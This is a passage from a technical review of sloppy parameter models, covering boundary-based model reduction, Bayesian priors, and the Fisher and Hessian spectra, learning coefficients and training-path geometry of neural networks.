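Each comparison used the same algorithm with and without the change, so the gains can be attributed to the change. However, the researchers chose difficult starting points, spreading them out until at least one standard algorithm gave noticeably uneven results. They acknowledge that success rates would have been much higher from the usual starting points, so users with good initial guesses may benefit less.

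Modellers can also keep parameters away from the edges by temporarily adding a penalty to the cost. Transtrum and colleagues tried this on the PC12 model, starting from 20 random parameter sets. They rescaled each parameter so that its expected value was about 1, then penalised very large or very small values. After a first fit, they removed the penalty and fitted again. The strongest penalties gave the fastest fits, and medium ones gave the highest success rate, even though the penalties could be centred on values that were wrong by a factor of about 100.

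### Searching stiff and sloppy directions separately

A more recent optimizer searches the stiff and sloppy directions in turn. Afonso, Guerra and Viegas (2026), in *Stochastic Hierarchical Data-Driven Optimization*, used it to model oxygen atoms recombining on the glass wall of a plasma reactor. They adjusted the 29 most uncertain of the model's 125 parameters to fit measurements under 225 conditions, 45 of which they kept for testing.

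In each round, the algorithm estimates the Hessian, divides its eigenvectors into stiff and sloppy groups, and minimises the misfit along the stiff directions. It then realigns the sloppy directions with the local curvature and searches along them. The next round starts with a new Hessian because the directions turn as the parameters change. The search ends when the stiff directions stop turning.

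The simulator doesn't provide derivatives, so computing a full Hessian takes 30 simulator runs. A version that probes only k random directions takes k + 1 runs. With k as small as 3 or 5, it reduced the misfit much faster than the full version during the first 20 iterations. This works when the stiffest directions dominate so strongly that even a few random probes detect them.

The optimizer converged faster than two global search methods and a local method that uses no derivatives. Trust Region Reflective, a good standard algorithm descended from the Levenberg-Marquardt method, eventually reached a similar misfit, so the optimizer's advantage over it was mainly speed in the middle of the search. All the methods started from the same single guess. Across five different splits of the data, the fitted model explained about 74% of the variation in the test measurements.

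Afonso and colleagues attribute the poorly determined parameters to sloppiness rather than a lack of data. The experimental-design results in the previous section give reason to doubt this, because all 225 measurements are of the same quantity, the probability that an oxygen atom recombines at the wall. Other kinds of measurement might determine more of the parameters.

### Removing parameters at the edges

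If an edge lies close enough to the current predictions, the simpler model there can replace the original. Transtrum and Qiu (2014), in *Model Reduction by Manifold Boundaries*, turned this into a procedure called the manifold boundary approximation method:

1. Compute the Fisher information matrix and find the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.
2. Follow a geodesic in that direction until it reaches an edge.
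3. Identify which parameters are approaching a limit, and take that limit in the equations. This removes one parameter.
4. Refit the simpler model to the original model's predictions, and repeat until removing another parameter would cost too much accuracy.

The geodesic is necessary because the sloppiest eigenvector usually mixes many parameters, and fixing such a mixture doesn't simplify the equations. In an example with eight parameters, Transtrum and Qiu found that the mixture gradually changed along the geodesic until it contained only one decay rate, which was approaching zero. The smallest eigenvalue also separated from the rest and approached zero, which marked the edge of the manifold.

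In the two-exponential model at a = 1 and b = 1.2, the geodesic can leave either way along the sloppy direction:

| Edge reached | Simpler model | Best refit | Distance from the original predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates become equal | 2 exp(−ct) | c = 1.095 | 0.0026 |
| b becomes infinite | exp(−at) | a = 0.45 | 0.40 |

With noise of 0.01, the modeller can accept the first simplification but not the second, which changes the predictions by 40 times the noise. In the next round, the remaining parameter c can only go to zero or infinity. Even the nearer edge is at a distance of 135 times the noise, so the reduction stops with one parameter left.

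The result depends on the precision of the data. If the noise were 0.0001, merging the two rates would change the predictions by 26 times the noise, and the modeller would have to keep both.

### From 48 parameters to 12

Transtrum and Qiu used the method to reduce the PC12 model from 48 parameters to 12 and from 15 independent differential equations to six. The smaller model fits the same data and makes the same predictions as the original, and its Fisher matrix has no very small eigenvalues.

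The limits have biological meanings. Some reactions switch off, some reach equilibrium, and some enzymes become saturated or never do. In one case, the method replaced a chain of reactions running from the protein C3G through Rap1, BRaf and Mek to Erk. Eight parameters described this chain in the original model, but the smaller one has a single parameter for the effect of C3G on Erk:

φ = (k₁/K₁) / (k₂/K₂) × k₃ / (k₄/K₄)

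As in the enzyme formula of the previous section, k is a reaction's top speed and K is the concentration at which it runs at half that speed. Subscripts 1 to 4 refer, in order, to switching BRaf on, switching BRaf off, BRaf activating Mek, and switching Mek off. In the smaller model, a drug that halves k₃ therefore has the same effect on Erk as a mutation that doubles k₄. The original model contains the same information, but it is hard to see among 48 constants.

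Transtrum and Qiu repeated the reduction from several parameter sets that fitted the data equally well and obtained the same smaller model each time. This matters because the data leave the starting values very uncertain. The smaller model may still fail in new experiments, because the method preserves only a chosen set of predictions. For example, φ contains k₁ and K₁ only as a ratio. Apgar and colleagues' simulated experiments distinguished the two parameters in such pairs by changing protein levels a hundredfold, and the smaller model would probably fail under those conditions.

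The method also needs a manifold with a hierarchy of edges. Transtrum and Qiu give the counterexample of a polynomial whose squared coefficients must add up to less than 1. Its manifold is an ellipsoid, which is thin in many directions but has no corners, so its boundary doesn't lead to a series of simpler models. They can't prove which models have suitable edges, but they expect such edges to be common because scientific models often combine processes that can saturate, switch off or reach equilibrium. For a chain of magnetic spins, the method reproduces a step of the renormalization group.

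### Why a generator's inertia can be sloppy

The boundary method identifies which parameters can be removed but doesn't show why. Kumar and colleagues looked for the reason in the eleven-parameter generator model. An earlier study had used the method to remove five of the model's parameters, starting with the rotor's damping and inertia. It was surprising that these two went first, because they govern how the rotor swings after a disturbance, the generator's most visible motion.

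This is because the swing dies out within roughly one second, and the measurements start three seconds after the disturbance. By then, the swing has shrunk to about three millionths of its original size. The remaining motion comes from slowly changing magnetic fields, which the rotor follows.

The swing leaves a small lasting shift in the magnetic fields, and its size depends on the inertia and damping. But a slightly different value of another parameter, such as one of the generator's electrical reactances, would produce almost exactly the same shift, so an observer can't use the shift to determine the inertia.

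When Kumar and colleagues set the fast motions to their settled state, four of the five removed parameters disappeared from the equations. They could also estimate the distance to each edge without computing a geodesic, using how strongly the predictions respond to a parameter when the others compensate. For the damping and the inertia, the estimates agreed with geodesic calculations to within 5%. The check is not fully independent, because they used the same theory to fill in the last 0.6% and 5.2% of the two geodesics, respectively. Their argument does not explain the fifth parameter, which is sloppy because it is a small part of a larger sum.

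The earlier study had suggested starting the rotor farther from its normal speed or changing the electrical load. Kumar and colleagues found that neither helps if recording still begins at three seconds. Recording the first two seconds instead makes inertia the best-determined parameter, with an error of about 0.1%. With realistic instrument noise, this early record determines nine parameters, compared with five for the late one. Both counts are optimistic because the calculation assumes that internal voltages can be measured.

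A model without inertia therefore approximates the late record well but the first two seconds poorly. The analysis covers only one generator and requires a clear separation between fast and slow motions. The boundary method doesn't need that separation, but it must be rerun for each new experiment.

### Sloppy effects that should stay

Some parameters have a weak but real effect, so a small eigenvalue alone isn't a good reason to remove them. This matters in symbolic regression, where a computer searches for a formula that fits the data. The search often produces formulas with unnecessary parts, and *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* presents a method for pruning them.

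The method measures how many error bars separate a fitted constant from a value that would simplify the formula, such as zero or infinity. It also checks whether two constants could be equal or opposite. If the distance is less than four error bars, the method makes the change, refits the formula and tests it on data left out of the fit. By default, it keeps the change only if the prediction error rises by no more than 10%.

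This test and the eigenvalues can give conflicting results. In a term θx², θ can be stiff because x is large, yet its best value may be indistinguishable from zero, so the term can be removed. Conversely, the parameter of a small correction term can be sloppy compared with the rest of the formula and still differ clearly from every value that would simplify it. The paper calls such directions "legitimate sloppy" and treats removing them as a modelling choice rather than a correction.

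The noise level determines whether the sloppy direction in the two-exponential model can be removed or should be kept. Merging the two rates is harmless with noise of 0.01 but not with noise of 0.0001, although the eigenvalue ratio is the same in both cases.

The researchers tested the method on seven problems in which the starting formula contained the true one, at two noise levels with 30 runs each. It recovered an equivalent formula with no surplus constants in 47% of runs. A version that could only set constants to zero did so in 15%, mainly because it left unnecessary constants in place. A version that always followed the sloppiest direction also did much worse than the full method and more often removed parts of the true formula.

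They also pruned formulas produced by an actual search. On one test function, pruning reduced the error in 70% of the formulas it changed when the noise was low, and in 96% when the noise was very high. On another function, with only 50 data points, pruning increased the error about as often as it reduced it.

The comparison shows that a modeller needs to check the distance to an edge as well as the size of the eigenvalue. It doesn't show that the boundary method itself performs badly, because the sloppiest-direction version doesn't follow geodesics, and formulas from an automated search probably contain more useless stiff terms than models built by scientists.

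### Priors and the volume of the manifold

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before the data arrive, and updates it with the data. A common choice when little is known is the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix. It gives equal weight to equal volumes of the manifold, so it doesn't depend on the choice of parameterization.

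Quinn and colleagues argue that the Jeffreys prior is a poor choice for sloppy models, because most of the manifold's volume lies far from the edges where the simple models are. In the two-exponential model, the Jeffreys density is zero wherever the rates are equal, and nine times as high at a = 0.3 and b = 2 as at a = 1 and b = 1.2.

The problem grows quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose a manifold is shaped like a box with ten thin directions, and a simple model lies at one end of each. In any one direction, only a fifth of the volume is within a tenth of the width from either end. Only 0.2¹⁰ of the volume, or about one ten-millionth, is that close to an end in all ten directions.

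Data can't correct this if the thin directions are narrower than the noise. The volume in those directions can even distort estimates of the parameters that the data do determine. If the ten thin widths are each 20% smaller in one part of the ribbon than in another, the prior gives that part only about a tenth as much weight per unit length, regardless of the data.

Quinn and colleagues instead recommend a prior that maximises mutual information, the amount an experiment is expected to reveal about the parameters. When a direction's width w is much smaller than the noise σ, the mutual information is approximately the variance of the predictions under the prior divided by 2σ². Putting half the weight at each end gives w²/(8σ²), and spreading it evenly gives w²/(24σ²). The best prior in such a direction therefore puts all its weight on the edges, where the simpler models are. In directions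 much wider than the noise, it also puts weight at points in between.

This prior is hard to compute, and because it consists of separate points, it gives zero probability to all parameter values between them. Quinn and colleagues also propose an approximation, projected maximum likelihood, which is much easier to sample and still favours the edges.

Both priors depend strongly on how much data the experimenter plans to collect. The two-exponential manifold is about 0.43 wide at the example point. If the noise were 0.4, the best prior for that cross-section alone would put weight only on its two ends, which are both single-rate models. If the noise were 0.01, the prior would also put weight on many models with two different rates.

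Two teams with the same knowledge would therefore start from different priors if one planned ten readings and the other ten thousand. A team that decided to extend its experiment would have to change its prior after seeing some of the data. The Jeffreys prior avoids this problem because repeating an experiment multiplies the Fisher matrix by a constant, which leaves the relative weights unchanged. A prior that depends on the amount of data is acceptable if the aim is to make good predictions from an experiment of known size, but it is hard to justify if the prior is supposed to describe what the researchers believed beforehand.

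## Fisher and Hessian spectra of trained neural networks

Researchers can compute a Fisher matrix for a neural network, whose parameters are its weights, just as they do for a model of a cell. Trained networks have a few very stiff directions and an enormous number of sloppy ones, but their eigenvalues only partly follow the even logarithmic spacing of a fully sloppy model. Many of the smallest eigenvalues arise because different weights can produce exactly the same predictions.

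### The Fisher matrix of a classifier

A classifier with C classes computes C scores for each input, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For each input, let p be the list of probabilities and J the table of rates at which the scores change with the weights. The Fisher matrix is

F = ⟨Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over inputs and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. If the network predicts numbers with Gaussian noise instead, the middle factor is constant and F has the same JᵀJ form as in the two-exponential model.

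The middle factor shrinks as the network becomes confident. With two classes it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Growing confidence can therefore lower every eigenvalue at once, so the ratios between eigenvalues are more informative than their absolute sizes.

Most published measurements concern the Hessian of the training loss. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, relate it to the Fisher matrix by splitting it into two parts:

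H = ⟨Jᵀ(∂²ℓ/∂f²)J⟩ + ⟨Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂f_c) ∇²f_c⟩

Here ℓ is the loss on one input, f_c is the score for class c, and ∇²f_c is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. The first part is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The second part, the residual, is zero if the network fits every label exactly.

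The smallest possible example has one hidden unit, two weights u and v, and output uvx. Suppose the only input is x = 1, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(uv − 1)².

| Weights | Output | Fisher eigenvalues | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| u = 2, v = 0.5 | 1 | 4.25 and 0 | 4.25 and 0 |
| u = 10, v = 0.1 | 1 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| u = 2, v = 1 | 2 | 5 and 0 | 5.85 and −0.85 |

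The Fisher matrix always has a zero eigenvalue here, because doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged. In the last row, the network's output differs from its target, and the residual makes one Hessian eigenvalue negative. The first three rows describe the same function, yet the larger eigenvalue ranges from 2 to 100. The rescaling objection to eigenvalues therefore applies to networks even when the units stay the same.

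### Measuring a matrix too large to store

Even a network with 410,880 weights, small by current standards, has a Hessian with 169 billion entries. Researchers avoid writing the matrix down. They only multiply it by chosen vectors v, which takes two calculations of the gradient of the loss L:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + hv) − ∇L(w − hv)] / 2h

The Lanczos method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, keeps the part that points in a new direction, and repeats. After m steps, it produces an m-by-m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H, starting with the most extreme. Averaging over several random starts gives an estimate of how many eigenvalues lie in each range. The method locates isolated large eigenvalues well, but it resolves the many eigenvalues near zero poorly unless m is large.

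The estimated spectrum also depends on the step h. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested several values of h on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Isolated large eigenvalues appeared only when h was between 0.0001 and 0.001. With smaller or larger steps, the estimated spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

### A few outliers above a dense bulk

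According to *PGrad* (2023), a paper on training methods, Sagun and colleagues showed in 2017 that many small eigenvalues form a bulk near zero, with a few much larger outliers. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao found the same pattern in 2019, and Papyan linked the outliers to the classes in the data. Gur-Ari and colleagues had meanwhile found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the space spanned by the top eigenvectors, so training hardly pushes the weights in other directions.

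This shape seems different from even logarithmic spacing, but a histogram with a linear axis can't distinguish the two well. If 1,000 eigenvalues are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over eight orders of magnitude, three quarters of them are less than 1% of the largest, and about 38 are more than half of it. Their histogram would also show a spike at zero with a thin tail.

Part of the bulk does look sloppy on a logarithmic axis. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) describes a classifier with about 270,000 weights that had learned its training data perfectly. It had as many stiff directions as classes. Below these, the density of eigenvalues was close to 1/λ, so they were spaced almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?* (Yang, Mao and Chaudhari, 2022) also reports eigenvalues spread evenly over an exponentially large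 range.

Other measurements suggest a power law. Granziol and Juarev cite work by Tang and colleagues, who found power-law spectra in image networks and in language models with fewer than a billion parameters. If the ith eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, for example, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of ten over the first 10, by another factor of ten over the next 90, and by another over the next 900. With sloppy spacing, each factor of ten would span the same number of eigenvalues. Both kinds of spectrum cover many orders of magnitude without a gap, and a short stretch of measured eigenvalues may not be enough to tell them apart.

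The estimate for the largest model measured so far is too rough to help settle the question. Granziol and Juarev estimated the Hessian spectrum of an open-weight OpenAI language model with 120 billion parameters, using text from Wikipedia. They ran only ten Lanczos steps, which give at most ten approximate eigenvalues per starting vector, and used sequences of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). They also didn't have enough computer memory to correct for accumulated rounding errors, although they argue that ten steps are too few for these errors to do much harm. They call their plot of the spectrum "only indicative", partly because they don't know what data OpenAI used for training.

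The estimate contains very large negative eigenvalues. The Fisher matrix can't have any, so these must come from the residual. If the estimate is right, the Hessian of this model on this text is a poor substitute for its Fisher matrix. Granziol and Juarev take the negative eigenvalues as evidence that the model has not memorised the text.

### Symmetries and the flat directions

Kühn and Rosenow explain most of the bulk by generalising the exchange between u and v. Take a network without nonlinearities that multiplies an input of N numbers by an N-by-N matrix W₁ and then by a C-by-N matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix M,

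(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁) = W₂W₁

so changing the weights in this way never changes the output. M has N² entries, and each gives an independent direction in which the network is exactly flat.

With N = 20 and C = 3, the network has 400 + 60 = 460 weights. The symmetry makes 400 of the Fisher eigenvalues zero. The output depends on the weights only through the 3-by-20 matrix W₂W₁, so the other 60 eigenvalues, one for each entry of that matrix, are generally positive. Of the 400 flat directions, 20 rescale a single hidden unit, as in the example with u and v, and the rest mix pairs of units. Swapping two hidden units also leaves the output unchanged, but it jumps to a distant set of weights, so it doesn't produce a zero eigenvalue.

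Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each hidden unit, most simply the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Kühn and Rosenow introduced it gradually by multiplying negative values by 1 − s, so that s = 0 gives the linear network and s = 1 the full ReLU. They used a "teacher" network to generate the correct outputs and computed the Hessian at the teacher's weights, where the fit is perfect and H equals F.

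The 20 rescalings stay exactly flat for every s, because multiplying a unit's input by a positive number multiplies its ReLU output by the same number. The other 380 eigenvalues rise from zero, nearly all of them as s². Moving along these directions doesn't change the linear network's output, so any change comes from the nonlinearity and is proportional to s. The Fisher matrix contains the square of that change.

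For this two-layer network with symmetric inputs, the Fisher matrix is exactly

F(s) = (1 − s/2)² F_linear + (s/2)² F_absolute

where F_absolute belongs to a network that uses absolute values instead of the ReLU. At s = 1 both parts have the same weight, ¼. The ReLU is therefore not a small change to the network. It breaks the symmetry only weakly because F_absolute has small eigenvalues along most of the formerly flat directions.

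At s = 1 the network has 63 large eigenvalues, then a small gap, then 397 smaller ones, including the 20 zeros. Three of the large ones are new. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the gradient of each of the three network outputs doesn't average to zero over the inputs, and this adds one outlier per output. This may be one reason the number of outliers in classifiers matches the number of classes.

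### A network trained on photographs

To test the explanation on real data, Kühn and Rosenow trained a three-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network has 410,880 weights and classified 53% of the test images correctly, which is normal for such a simple design. Before training, they rescaled the images so that the 100 strongest patterns, which carry 90% of the variance, all varied equally. Adding the same constant to every class score doesn't change the softmax output, so ten classes give nine independent outputs. The linear version of the network should therefore have 100 × 9 = 900 high-curvature directions.

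| Kind of direction in the linear version | Number |
|---|---|
| Flat for any input, because of symmetry | 383,232 |
| Nearly flat, because the input pattern hardly varies | 26,748 |
| High curvature | 900 |

They then computed the 5,000 stiffest eigenvectors of the real ReLU network and measured the share of each that lay in the 409,980 flat or nearly flat directions. For a random vector, this share would be 0.998. It was close to zero for the 900 stiffest eigenvectors, apart from nine outliers, and close to 1 for the rest. The high shares are weak evidence because a random vector would also have one, but the low shares are very unlikely to occur by chance.

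Kühn and Rosenow also checked a small convolutional network, in which the same 11 weights slide along the input. The network is linear, and its edges, rather than a nonlinearity, break the symmetry. The 11 flattest eigenvectors lay almost entirely within the span of the 11 predicted directions, compared with a share of only 0.055 for a random vector.

Together these tests convincingly explain why networks of this kind have so many tiny eigenvalues, but not how the eigenvalues are spaced. The sharp change after the 900th eigenvector also depends on rescaling the images. With the original images, the change was gradual because the uneven variances of the input patterns spread out the curvatures.

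### What the input data contribute

The effect of the inputs is easiest to see in a linear model with output w·x and squared error. Its Jacobian is the input x, so its Fisher matrix is proportional to the input correlation matrix ⟨xxᵀ⟩. If the amplitude of one pattern of pixels varies a thousand times less than that of another, its eigenvalue is a million times smaller. The weight on the faint pattern can change a great deal with little effect on the output, because the pattern is barely present in the inputs.

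Yang and colleagues found that the correlation matrices of typical classification datasets have sloppy spectra, in which the eigenvalues drop sharply at first and then spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Mao and colleagues found nearly even spacing in photographs, numerical representations of text, and recordings of birds. The Fisher and Hessian spectra of trained networks have a similar form, and Yang and colleagues give two theorems that connect them to the spectra of the data.

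Their first theorem bounds the sum of the eigenvalues of F, and likewise of H, by a multiple of the total variance of the inputs, where the multiple depends on the sizes of the weights. The second bounds each eigenvalue of a single layer's block of the Fisher matrix by a multiple of the corresponding eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of the signals entering that layer. If these signals are sloppy, the eigenvalues of the block must therefore fall off at least as fast as those of the correlation matrix.

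Neither of these upper limits determines how the eigenvalues of the full matrix are spaced. The sum of the eigenvalues doesn't determine their individual sizes, and the layer-by-layer result leaves out interactions between layers. These interactions are strong in language models. When Granziol and Juarev ignored them in the Hessian of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the product of the Hessian and a random vector was off by about 94% of its size.

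The labels also affect the spectrum. *Optimization and variability can coexist* repeats its classifier's training with shuffled labels. The network could still fit them perfectly, but medium and large eigenvalues became more common during training and the very smallest became rarer. The images were the same in both runs, so their correlations alone can't determine the spectrum.

Symmetry explains why a huge number of directions are flat or nearly flat whatever the inputs are, and the uneven variance of the inputs helps to explain why the remaining eigenvalues decline gradually.

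### From small eigenvalues to a limit on test error

Yang and colleagues suggest that sloppy data help networks generalize, or perform well on new examples. Networks they trained on non-sloppy inputs generalized poorly and did not develop the same spectra. This fits the suggestion but doesn't prove it, because changing the inputs also changes the task.

They also derived a guaranteed limit on the error. It uses the PAC-Bayes theorem, which applies to a network whose weights vary randomly according to a distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

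true error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

P is a distribution fixed before training, and KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between Q and P. The limit is low only if Q stays close to P and still fits the data. *Learning Capacity* (2023) explains that a sloppy Hessian helps because Q can spread widely along the sloppy directions without spoiling the fit, and needs to be narrow only along the stiff ones.

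Yang and colleagues obtained an error limit of 0.32 for a network with about 0.8 million weights trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. If each weight contributed one unit to the divergence, the square root would be about 2.6 with MNIST's 60,000 training images, and a limit above 1 is useless because the error rate can never exceed 1. A limit of 0.32 means that the divergence is at most about 12,000, or 0.015 per weight.

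They also defined an effective dimension, the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold proportional to 1/(n − 1). For this network it is about 2,500, or 0.3% of the number of weights. If the eigenvalues near the threshold are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the effective dimension grows slowly with the amount of data, because each tenfold increase in data adds only a fixed number of dimensions.

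A limit of 0.32 still allows an error rate of almost a third, whereas ordinary networks of this kind misclassify only about 2% of new MNIST digits. The limit shows that having more weights than examples need not ruin generalization, but it leaves most of the network's accuracy unexplained. It also assumes a flat solution and doesn't explain why training found one. Yang and colleagues obtained more accurate limits by numerical optimization, using a P that depends on the data distribution.

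### Exactly flat directions and the local learning coefficient

The Fisher matrix assigns zero to every direction in which the predictions don't change to first order, so it doesn't distinguish between these directions. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with these cases. In this theory, a model is regular if its parameters are structurally identifiable and its Fisher matrix never has a zero eigenvalue, and singular otherwise. Networks with hidden layers are singular.

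For a regular model with d parameters, Bayesian model selection charges a penalty of (d/2) log n for complexity. This is a version of the fixed penalty per parameter that Quinn and colleagues criticised. In a singular model the penalty is λ log n, where λ can be much smaller than d/2. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version of λ for a single trained network, based on the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

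V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Halving the tolerance ε takes about λ extra bits of precision in the weights.

If the loss curves upwards quadratically in some directions and is perfectly flat in all the others, λ is half the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues. This rule does not hold for other shapes of the loss.

| Loss near its minimum | Half the number of nonzero eigenvalues | λ |
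|---|---|---|
| u² + v², at the origin | 1 | 1 |
| (uv − 1)², at any perfect fit | ½ | ½ |
| u²v², at the origin | 0 | ½ |
| u²v⁴, at the origin | 0 | ¼ |

The second and third rows show the two-weight network with targets of 1 and 0, respectively. With a target of 0, the perfect fits form two lines that cross at the origin. The Hessian is zero there, as if both weights were free, but changing both weights at once raises the loss. The local learning coefficient accounts for these crossings, and for directions in which the loss rises only as the fourth power of distance or more slowly. It also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters, so the rescaling objection does not apply to it.

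Calculating λ exactly is usually impossible, so Lau and colleagues estimate it. They move the weights randomly, with a pull that keeps them near the trained solution, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The estimate is this rise multiplied by n/log n. In networks without nonlinearities, where the exact value is known from theory, the estimates were accurate for models with up to 100 million parameters.

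For ResNet18, a standard image network, there is no exact value of λ to check estimates against. Lau and colleagues compared ResNet18 networks they trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. This is a correlation across training settings, and the individual estimates can't be interpreted on their own until someone can calibrate them.

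### Nearly flat directions at a finite scale

λ is defined in the limit of vanishing ε, so a nearly flat direction affects it very differently from an exactly flat one. When the network with 460 weights is linear, only 60 directions affect the loss and λ is 30. Any nonlinearity, however slight, leaves only the 20 rescalings flat, so λ jumps to 220. At s = 0.001, the formerly flat directions have eigenvalues about a million times smaller than with a full ReLU. They might never be detectable with a realistic dataset, yet each adds as much to λ as the stiffest direction.

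Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore keep the tolerance finite and measure the slope at that scale:

λ(ε) = ε × d log V(ε) / dε

The paper's example is a single weight w with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The quartic term dominates at large tolerances, where λ(ε) is ¼, and the quadratic term dominates at tolerances well below c⁴, where λ(ε) is ½. The paper gives the crossover as c^(1/4), but the two terms are equal when each is c⁴. With c = 0.1, an observer who can't measure loss differences below 0.0001 would not notice the quadratic term.

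They apply this to a "behavioral loss", which measures how far a network's outputs move from those of the original network. At the original weights, its Hessian is proportional to the Fisher matrix for squared error. Bushnaq and colleagues call 2λ(ε) the effective parameter count. When the behavioral loss is close to quadratic, this is roughly the number of Fisher eigenvalues above a threshold proportional to ε, much like Yang and colleagues' effective dimension, so a sufficiently sloppy direction counts as flat at a finite scale. How to choose ε remains an open problem, comparable to choosing a cut-off between stiff and sloppy in the generator model.

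### Telling sloppy directions from dead ones

A tiny eigenvalue at one set of weights isn't enough to tell whether a direction is sloppy or degenerate. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, distinguishes the two by following the Fisher matrix as the weights approach a perfect fit. If the divergence from the true distribution grows as t^(2k) at distance t from the perfect fit, the Fisher information along that direction scales as t^(2(k − 1)), and the direction contributes 1/(2k) to the learning coefficient λ.

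| k | Fisher information as t shrinks | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (regular, even if very sloppy) | Stays constant | 1/2 |
| 2 | Falls as t² | 1/4 |
| 3 | Falls as t⁴ | 1/6 |
| No finite k (exact symmetry) | Always zero | 0 |

The two-exponential model contains both cases. If the true rates are 1 and 1.2, the eigenvalue of the sloppy direction settles at 13.7 as the estimate approaches the truth. If the true rates are both 1.1, moving them apart by equal amounts changes the predictions in proportion to the square of the gap, so the divergence grows as the gap's fourth power and k is 2. The smaller eigenvalue is again 13.7 at a = 1 and b = 1.2, but it falls to 3.5 at a = 1.05 and b = 1.15. Halving the gap therefore reduces it about fourfold, consistent with the t² rule. This direction contributes ¼ to λ instead of ½, so the two-parameter model has λ = ¾.

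Shirodkar's method calculates λ from ordinary gradients, without the random sampling that Lau and colleagues use. It recovers the exponents to three decimal places when the researcher sets t by hand along a known direction. During a real training run, however, the shrinking training error reduces all the gradients together, and the measurements can then follow a clean power law with the wrong exponent. The sampling method also works at complicated crossings where the individual dead directions can't be identified.

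## The paths that neural networks take through prediction space

Fisher and Hessian spectra describe a network at a single set of weights, and they change when someone rescales those weights. Comparing networks by their predictions avoids both limitations. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) tracked networks' predictions over more than two thousand training runs and found that very different networks pass through much the same small part of prediction space while learning to classify images.

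### A classifier as a single point

Suppose a network sorts N images into C classes. It gives C probabilities for each image, and these add up to 1, so only C − 1 of them can vary freely. Its predictions for all the images are therefore described by N(C − 1) numbers, which are the coordinates of one point in prediction space. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, this space has 450,000 dimensions. The dimension doesn't depend on the number of weights, so networks with 0.3 million and 44 million weights are points in the same space.

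Untrained networks usually start near a point called "ignorance", which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C for every image. Training takes a network along a path from there towards "truth", the point that gives the correct class a probability of 1 for every image. The region that such paths cover is the training manifold. It may be far smaller than the model manifold, which for deep networks includes fits to random labels that ordinary training never reaches.

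### Measuring the distance between two networks

Mao and colleagues used the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the images:

d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pᵤⁿ(c) pᵥⁿ(c))

Here pᵤⁿ(c) is the probability network u assigns to class c for image n. The inner sum is the overlap between the two networks' probabilities for that image, which is 1 if the networks agree exactly and 0 if each is certain of a different class. With ten classes, the overlap between ignorance and truth is √(1/10) on every image, so the distance between them is ½ log 10, or 1.15. A network's distance from truth is always half its cross-entropy loss.

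The logarithm matters because the overlap for a whole dataset is the product of the overlaps for its images. If two networks have an overlap of 0.999 on each of 50,000 images, the product is about 10⁻²². A distance based on this product would be close to its maximum for nearly every pair of networks. Quinn and colleagues note in their 2021 review that a low-dimensional Euclidean picture can't show many points that are all equally far apart, because m such points need m − 1 dimensions. The Bhattacharyya distance avoids this problem by averaging the logarithm of the overlap over the images and flipping its sign, which gives 0.001 for these two networks.

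Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing probabilistic models*, derived the same distance with a method from statistical physics. They imagined observing k independent copies of a system and divided the squared distance between two models by k. If s is the overlap for one copy, the result is 8(1 − sᵏ)/k, which approaches −8 log s as k approaches zero. For predictions with Gaussian noise, this limit is the ordinary squared distance in units of σ, so it extends the geometry of the two-exponential model to classifiers.

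### Turning distances into a picture

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points is most spread out. Intensive principal component analysis, or InPCA, does the same for probability distributions, starting from a table of distances:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of models.
2. Subtract each entry's row average and column average, add the overall average, and multiply by −½.
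3. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, and sort them by size, ignoring signs.
4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue's size. This gives every model's position along one axis.

Bhattacharyya distances are not squared lengths in Euclidean space, as an example with one image and two classes shows. If they were, no eigenvalue would be negative and the method would reduce to PCA.

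| Model | Probabilities | Position on axis 1 | Position on axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.256 |
| Confident in the first class | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.635 | −0.128 |
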